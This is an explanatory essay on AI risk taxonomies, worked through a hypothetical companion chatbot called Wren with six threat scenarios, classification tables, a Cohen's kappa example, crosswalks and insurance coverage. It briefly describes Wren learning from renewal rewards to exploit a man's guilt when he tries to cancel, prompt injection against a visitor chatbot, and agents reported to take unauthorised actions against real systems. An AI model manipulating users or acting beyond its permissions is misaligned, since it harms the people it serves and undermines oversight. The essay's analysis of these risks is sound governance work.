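| Wrong medical answer | The model makes mistakes in confident prose, and the user has nobody to ask | A father gives his daughter twice the safe dose of a painkiller | Her liver is damaged | The start-up, which can take doses from a checked reference |
| Disinformation campaign | Wren writes fluent posts in many languages at almost no cost | A political group posts 50,000 comments under invented names, claiming that polling stations have closed | Some people don't vote | The social network, which can see that the accounts act together |
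| Personalised fraud | Wren can imitate a person's writing, and a fraudster has stolen some emails | A woman sends $8,000 to someone posing as her brother | She loses her savings | Her bank, which can delay the payment |
| Help with a cyberattack | The model can find and exploit software flaws, and a clinic hasn't updated its server | An attacker locks the clinic's records | The clinic cancels operations | The model's developer, which can add safeguards for every product that uses the model |
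| Manipulation by the chatbot | The start-up rewarded Wren in training for conversations that led to renewals | Wren plays on a man's guilt when he tries to cancel | He keeps paying for something he doesn't want | The start-up, which can change what it rewards |
| Emotional over-reliance | Wren is warm and always available, and the user is lonely | Over several months, she stops seeing her friends | She becomes isolated, and an update to Wren's personality distresses her | The start-up, which can change how Wren responds |

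The "best placed" actor is the one able to prevent the harm most reliably at a reasonable cost, even if, like the bank, it did nothing wrong. Some of the choices are debatable. The clinic could have updated its server, and the developer's safeguards won't help if the attacker switches to another company's model. The register should therefore name a second actor for the cyberattack.

The actor best placed to intervene may also have no legal duty to do so. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no developer of the most advanced models. Where duties exist, they mostly fall on the companies that deploy, buy or host AI. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions has a binding rule requiring developers to evaluate their models. If the clinic were in one of them, the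 start-up could have more legal duties than the developer, even though the developer could do more to prevent the attack.

### Where the six entries go

The next two tables apply the earlier classifications to Wren. Some placements are judgment calls. The tables leave out Google's list of misuse tactics because it would cover only the campaign, the fraud and the cyberattack.

| Threat | DeepMind's 2022 list | Sorted by cause | MIT repository | NIST profile |
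|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medical answer | Misinformation | Malfunction | False information, lack of capability or over-reliance | Confabulation |
| Disinformation campaign | Malicious uses | Misuse | Disinformation and influence at scale | Information integrity |
| Personalised fraud | Malicious uses | Misuse | Fraud and targeted manipulation | Information integrity or information security |
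| Help with a cyberattack | Malicious uses | Misuse | Cyberattacks and mass harm | Information security |
| Manipulation by the chatbot | Human-computer interaction | Malfunction, with difficulty | AI pursuing its own goals, or loss of human agency | No clear entry |
| Emotional over-reliance | Human-computer interaction | Systemic risk | Over-reliance | Human-AI configuration |

| Threat | EU Code | Company capability thresholds | China's TC260 | World Internet Conference |
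|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medical answer | Candidate | None | Inherent or application | Critical systems, if home use counts |
| Disinformation campaign | Compulsory if it targets a large population | Google only, if the harm is severe | Application | Information integrity |
| Personalised fraud | Candidate | None | Application | Misuse and crime |
| Help with a cyberattack | Compulsory if attacks are large-scale | OpenAI and Google | Application | Misuse and crime |
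| Manipulation by the chatbot | Disputed | Google only, if the harm is severe | Application or derivative | Social cognition |
| Emotional over-reliance | Candidate | None | Application or derivative | Social cognition |

The classifications sort the cyberattack most consistently, because it has an obvious offender and most classifications have a category for people who use AI to commit crimes. They differ much more on harms that nobody intended.

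**Manipulation by the chatbot** is the hardest entry to classify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses manipulation mainly as malicious use, but nobody asked Wren to make the man feel guilty. The start-up rewarded renewals, and Wren learned a tactic that produced them. "Malfunction" fits only if the start-up intended something different from what it rewarded. Under the EU Code, ten million users would probably count as a large population, but a developer could argue that manipulation nobody planned isn't "strategic". A team working only from the NIST profile might not list the threat.

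Classifying the case as "misuse" or "malfunction" would not lead the start-up's investigators to the staff who chose renewals as a target and could fix the cause.

The **wrong medical answer** has many labels for a different reason. The labels describe different parts of one chain of events. The start-up would do better to label each part than to argue over one label for the whole chain.

### In or out of "systemic risk"

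"Systemic risk" can mean harm from the widespread use of AI, or it can have the EU's narrower legal meaning, and the same threat can qualify under one meaning but not the other.

| Threat | Systemic in the societal sense? | Systemic in the EU sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a cyberattack | No, because someone intends the harm | Yes, if the model enables large-scale attacks |
| Emotional over-reliance | Yes, as a risk to human autonomy | Only if the developer decides that it is |

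In a footnote, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns readers about the two meanings and describes the EU's version as concerning "risks of large-scale harm". This is looser than the law because it omits the requirement that a risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities. A reader relying on it could conclude that ten million users were enough for over-reliance to fall within the EU's version.

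The number of users still matters under the Code. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* says that developers should consider current and projected adoption rates when they identify systemic risks. A developer that expects chatbots like Wren to double their users should therefore consider the harm with twice as many users. This makes it harder to dismiss over-reliance as too small a risk, but it doesn't settle whether the risk is specific to advanced models.

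Smaller disinformation campaigns can also be candidates. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the examples a developer must draw on include potential harm to democratic processes. A campaign in a single town might be too small to count as compulsory "harmful manipulation", but the developer would still have a reason to consider it because of that example.

Wren's register should therefore always specify "systemic (societal)" or "systemic (EU)", which would prevent a serious misunderstanding.

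### Would two people sort the threats alike?

The start-up can test a sorting rule before relying on it. Suppose two employees, Ana and Ben, independently sort the same 40 register entries into malfunction, misuse and systemic risk (in the societal sense). They agree on 30 entries, or 75%.

| | Ben: malfunction | Ben: misuse | Ben: systemic | Ana's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana: malfunction** | 14 | 0 | 6 | 20 |
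| **Ana: misuse** | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Ana: systemic** | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| **Ben's total** | 16 | 12 | 12 | 40 |

Ana and Ben would have agreed on some entries even if they had assigned the labels at random. Ana put 50% of the entries under malfunction and Ben put 40% there, so they would both choose it by chance for 0.50 × 0.40 = 20% of entries. The same calculation gives 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5% each for misuse and systemic risk. Chance agreement is the sum, 35%.

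Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.75 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) = 0.40 / 0.65 ≈ 0.62

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Ana and Ben achieved about 62% of the agreement possible beyond chance. With only 40 entries, the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8.

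The table is more useful than the score because it shows where the two raters disagreed. All ten disagreements involve "systemic". At least one rater used that label for 16 entries, but both used it for only six. They never confused misuse with malfunction, so rewriting those two definitions would be a waste of time.

Ana and Ben should next read the ten entries together, because disagreements can have several causes:

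- **The categories overlap.** An entry might describe a chatbot that gives worse answers to less educated users. Ana sees an error, and Ben sees growing inequality. The rule has to specify which takes priority, or allow two labels.
- **The entry is vague.** If it says only "over-reliance", Ana may imagine a doctor who copies a wrong dose while Ben imagines a generation that can't do arithmetic. Someone should rewrite the entry, because a better definition of "systemic" wouldn't help.
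- **They are sorting different things.** Ana may be labelling the event and Ben the consequence.
- **Nothing fits.** Both may have chosen the least bad label for Wren's manipulation of the man who wanted to cancel. The start-up might need a new category for harm that results from its own business decisions.

After changing the rule, they should test it on new entries, since they have already discussed the answers to the first 40.

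Kappa can mislead when nearly everything belongs in one category. Suppose two raters each put 38 of 40 entries under malfunction and two under misuse, but chose different entries for misuse. They would agree on 36 of 40, or 90%. Chance agreement would be 90.5%, so kappa would be slightly below zero. The low score would reflect their failure to agree on any case of misuse, but would obscure their agreement on 36 malfunctions.

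A high kappa doesn't prove that a rule is useful, either. Ana and Ben could agree perfectly if they sorted threats by the first letter of each threat's name, but nobody would learn from the sorting who should act.

### Translating one scheme into another

A company that sells Wren in several countries can't choose just one classification. It could use a crosswalk, a table that matches entries in one scheme to entries in another. The auditing firm Eticas has built one between its own taxonomy and 18 outside frameworks.

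The taxonomy has 70 specific risks in ten categories. Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade each risk's matches in other schemes as exact, close, broader, narrower or related. The leak of personal information, for example, is an exact match for an MIT subdomain, a close match for NIST's data privacy entry and a narrower match for the EU AI Act's clause on attacks on confidentiality. The grades are useful because a plain table of matches would suggest that a company that has dealt with one entry has dealt with them all.

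Exact matches can be rare. Eticas links its entry on worse outcomes for protected groups to ten entries in eight frameworks, and grades nine of the links as close, one as broad and none as exact. Some of those frameworks list harms while others list activities, such as carrying out an impact assessment, and a harm can't exactly match an activity.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues also checked their taxonomy against NIST's twelve risks. It covers seven directly and four partly, and they acknowledge a gap on intellectual property. They prefer reporting a gap to claiming a weak match. This is the right policy for a crosswalk because users will probably check a blank entry but may trust a bad match.

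Their main finding is that 11 of the 18 frameworks have no match for Eticas's category of AI agents, meaning systems that plan, use tools and act with little human involvement. Five frameworks have a close match, and the EU's AI Act and NIST's older framework have only weaker ones. Most frameworks lack a match because governments and standards bodies take years to agree on a framework, whereas agents came into wide use in about eighteen months.

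If the start-up let Wren send emails and delete files, it would need an entry for an agent that takes an instruction too far. Based on the crosswalk, the start-up would not rely on the AI Act or ISO's standard to find such threats, and would also consult lists written for agents.

The gap is probably smaller than the crosswalk suggests, though. Eticas mapped version 2.0 of China's framework, and TC260 has since added four kinds of agent risk in version 3.0. The crosswalk shows no match in the MIT repository either, although MIT has a subdomain for multi-agent risks and Eticas includes such risks in its agent category. The EU's Code, which isn't among the 18 frameworks, lists autonomous operation and tool use as sources of risk.

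The crosswalk helps least with Wren's lonely user. Eticas puts over-reliance in a category called "Autonomy and Agency", which it considers "emerging" and hasn't published. A translation would be especially valuable here because emotional over-reliance is one of the threats that the classifications treat most differently.

### Eight domains for one set of records

Dhiman instead aims to let a company keep one set of controls and evidence for three documents: ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO's management standard for AI), NIST's older framework and the EU's AI Act. The proposal has eight domains, which Dhiman expects to stay the same when deadlines and legal details change. The right-hand column applies these domains to Wren.

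| Domain | What the start-up might keep on file |
|---|---|
| Accountability and organisational governance | The owner of each register entry |
| Risk and impact assessment | The six scenarios, with estimates of likelihood and severity |
| Data governance and quality | The origin of the drug reference that Wren consults |
| Transparency, documentation and records | Notices to users and logs of Wren's answers |
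| Human oversight and autonomy | The names of staff who can switch Wren off |
| Robustness, accuracy and security | Results from dosing tests and simulated attacks |
| Monitoring after release | Complaints, incidents and what the company did about them |
| Value chain and general-purpose AI | The contract with the model's developer |

The domains sort the company's work, whereas the other schemes sort threats. The wrong medical answer would appear in all eight domains, since somebody has to be responsible for the entry, check the drug reference, test the answers and so on. Sorting by work is convenient for a company facing three auditors, but the start-up could fill every domain with documents about wrong doses and still overlook fraud.

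Dhiman insists on three separate verdicts on risk. Under the AI Act, a system's tier depends largely on whether its intended purpose is on a list. NIST asks organisations to measure risk in context, and ISO asks them to assess it as part of running the organisation. These verdicts can differ. A tool that helps radiologists decide which scans to read first is legally high-risk even if careful measurement shows little danger. Wren could have no listed purpose but a great deal of measured harm. Averaging the verdicts would hide a legal duty in the first case and a real danger in the second.

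Dhiman acknowledges two limits of the proposal. An ISO certificate shows that a company has a working management system, but not that a particular product complies with the AI Act. Nobody has yet tested the eight domains in a field study, so the promised savings are plausible but unproven.

Some of the pairings are also weak. In the human oversight category, Dhiman matches the AI Act's article on supervising high-risk systems with NIST's human-AI configuration, which includes emotional attachment. A radiologist can supervise a tool and overrule it, but a lonely woman talking to Wren at midnight isn't supervising anything. Evidence that staff can switch Wren off therefore wouldn't show that the woman is safe.

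### How insurers divide the same threats

Insurers sort threats by policy because they have to decide which losses they will pay for. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, add-ons and exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations. They discussed disagreements and, if they still couldn't agree, chose the more cautious code.

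| Insurer's public position | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the threat expressly | 243 | 17.0% |
| Neither clearly covers nor excludes it ("silent") | 127 | 8.9% |
| Excludes it | 91 | 6.4% |
| No public position, or not relevant | 969 | 67.8% |

Threats that look alike to an engineer can fall under different insurance policies. If Wren recommends the wrong dose because the model made a mistake, the start-up's claim might fall under new AI liability insurance, since eight of the products expressly cover hallucination. If Wren recommends the same dose because someone planted false figures in its drug reference, an insurer might treat the loss as a cyber intrusion. The child's injury would be the same in both cases, but the start-up might have bought only one of the two policies.

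One fraud can also involve two insurance policies. When criminals use a fake video of an executive to obtain a payment, an insurance add-on may cover the cost of responding to the video. The company's crime insurance may reimburse the stolen money, depending on its wording.

These distinctions give the start-up a practical reason to record the source of each threat in detail. If its register lists only "wrong answer", its insurance broker won't know which insurance to buy.

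However, the insurers' scheme is a poor substitute for the others. Its 55 threats come largely from security catalogues. They include deepfake fraud and AI-enhanced phishing, but none plainly covers disinformation campaigns or emotional dependence. "Trust exploitation" is probably the closest to Wren's manipulation of its user.

The availability of insurance is also weak evidence of how common a threat is. Only three products expressly cover deepfake fraud, although it was the most frequent recent threat in the companion study of 3,054 incidents that Leung and colleagues cite. Seven cover model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, but the companion study found no incidents of it. The main study relies on what insurers say publicly, including in their marketing, so an insurer might not pay a particular claim even if the study lists the threat as covered.

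Insurers use "systemic" in a third sense, for losses that hit many insured companies at once. They can afford to pay for one company's losses because most other companies don't have the same accident in the same week. If a developer released a faulty update, thousands of products built on its model could fail together. A wrong dose from Wren could then be part of a systemic loss, although it is a malfunction when sorted by cause and only a candidate under the EU Code. Leung and colleagues found no insurance product that covers such losses as they accumulate across companies.

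### Starting from the use

The start-up has six threats and many labels, but it still doesn't know which threats deserve most of its attention. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) argue in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* that this is a general weakness of taxonomies. A list can define a risk well and still give little guidance on whether that risk matters for a particular use. For example, false statements are dangerous in a summary of a legal contract but may be harmless when someone is brainstorming ideas for a story.

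The researchers, who work at IBM, propose to start with the use and ask questions about it. Their framework has four requirements:

1. Look for risks in every part of the system: the general field of use, the specific problem, the setting, the data, the model and the prompts.
2. Let the use determine which risks are relevant.
3. Match each risk to the part it comes from, and to the stage of development at which somebody can know about it.
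4. Make the questions understandable to people who aren't experts in AI risk.

To try this out, Piorkowski and colleagues took five risks from IBM's taxonomy, including hallucination, toxic output and prompt injection. Five specialists wrote down 14 conditions under which these risks might arise. The researchers turned the conditions into questions and divided them among three questionnaires.

Their example is a chatbot that answers visitors' questions at a tourist attraction. The project's owner first describes the problem, the users and the people affected. One question is whether people will write any of the input. Visitors will, and some could be malicious, so the framework flags prompt injection as a potential risk. Once the company has chosen a model, a data scientist checks whether its developer screened the training data for toxic content. If the documents don't cover this, the researchers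 recommend flagging the risk, because there is no evidence that the model is safe. A final questionnaire covers whether the model's licence allows this use. Reviewers then decide which flagged risks are relevant.

This is a clear improvement on giving the project's owner a list of 1,725 entries. People answer questions only about what they are likely to know, and the company can reuse what it has learned about a model in later projects. The method would also distinguish Wren from the visitors' chatbot. A visitor who spends two minutes asking about opening hours is unlikely to become emotionally dependent, but Wren's users come back every day and it remembers them.

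Companies still need taxonomies, despite the argument against them. The IBM researchers' questions come from a taxonomy, so a threat missing from the taxonomy would probably be missing from the questionnaires too. The researchers don't use their framework to rank risks, and they deliberately leave out effects on jobs, communities and the environment. They also present it as an initial design, and haven't shown that project owners who use it find more of the risks that matter.

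A further problem is that Wren is meant to answer almost anything. If the start-up wrote that on the first questionnaire, nearly every risk would be relevant. It should instead fill in a separate questionnaire for each main use, such as asking about medicines, writing code or talking about feelings. The start-up can check the logs to see which uses are common, and it should add a questionnaire when a new use appears.

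Some threats are hard to find by examining any single use of a model. Schwab and colleagues point out that a model acquires its capabilities in training and that every product built on it inherits them. A company making a recipe app on Wren's model would have no reason to ask about cyberattacks, yet the model could help with one if someone got past the app's restrictions. Testing the model itself can reveal such abilities. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported 19 cases, across ten test runs, in which agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people.

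The two approaches therefore suit different companies. The developer should test what its model can do, whatever its customers plan to build, and give them the results. The start-up should begin with its users, because the developer can't know that a father will ask Wren about painkillers or that a lonely woman will talk to it every night. For the cyberattack, the start-up should record both the developer's test results and its own answers in its register. Their contract should require the developer to send new results whenever it updates the model.
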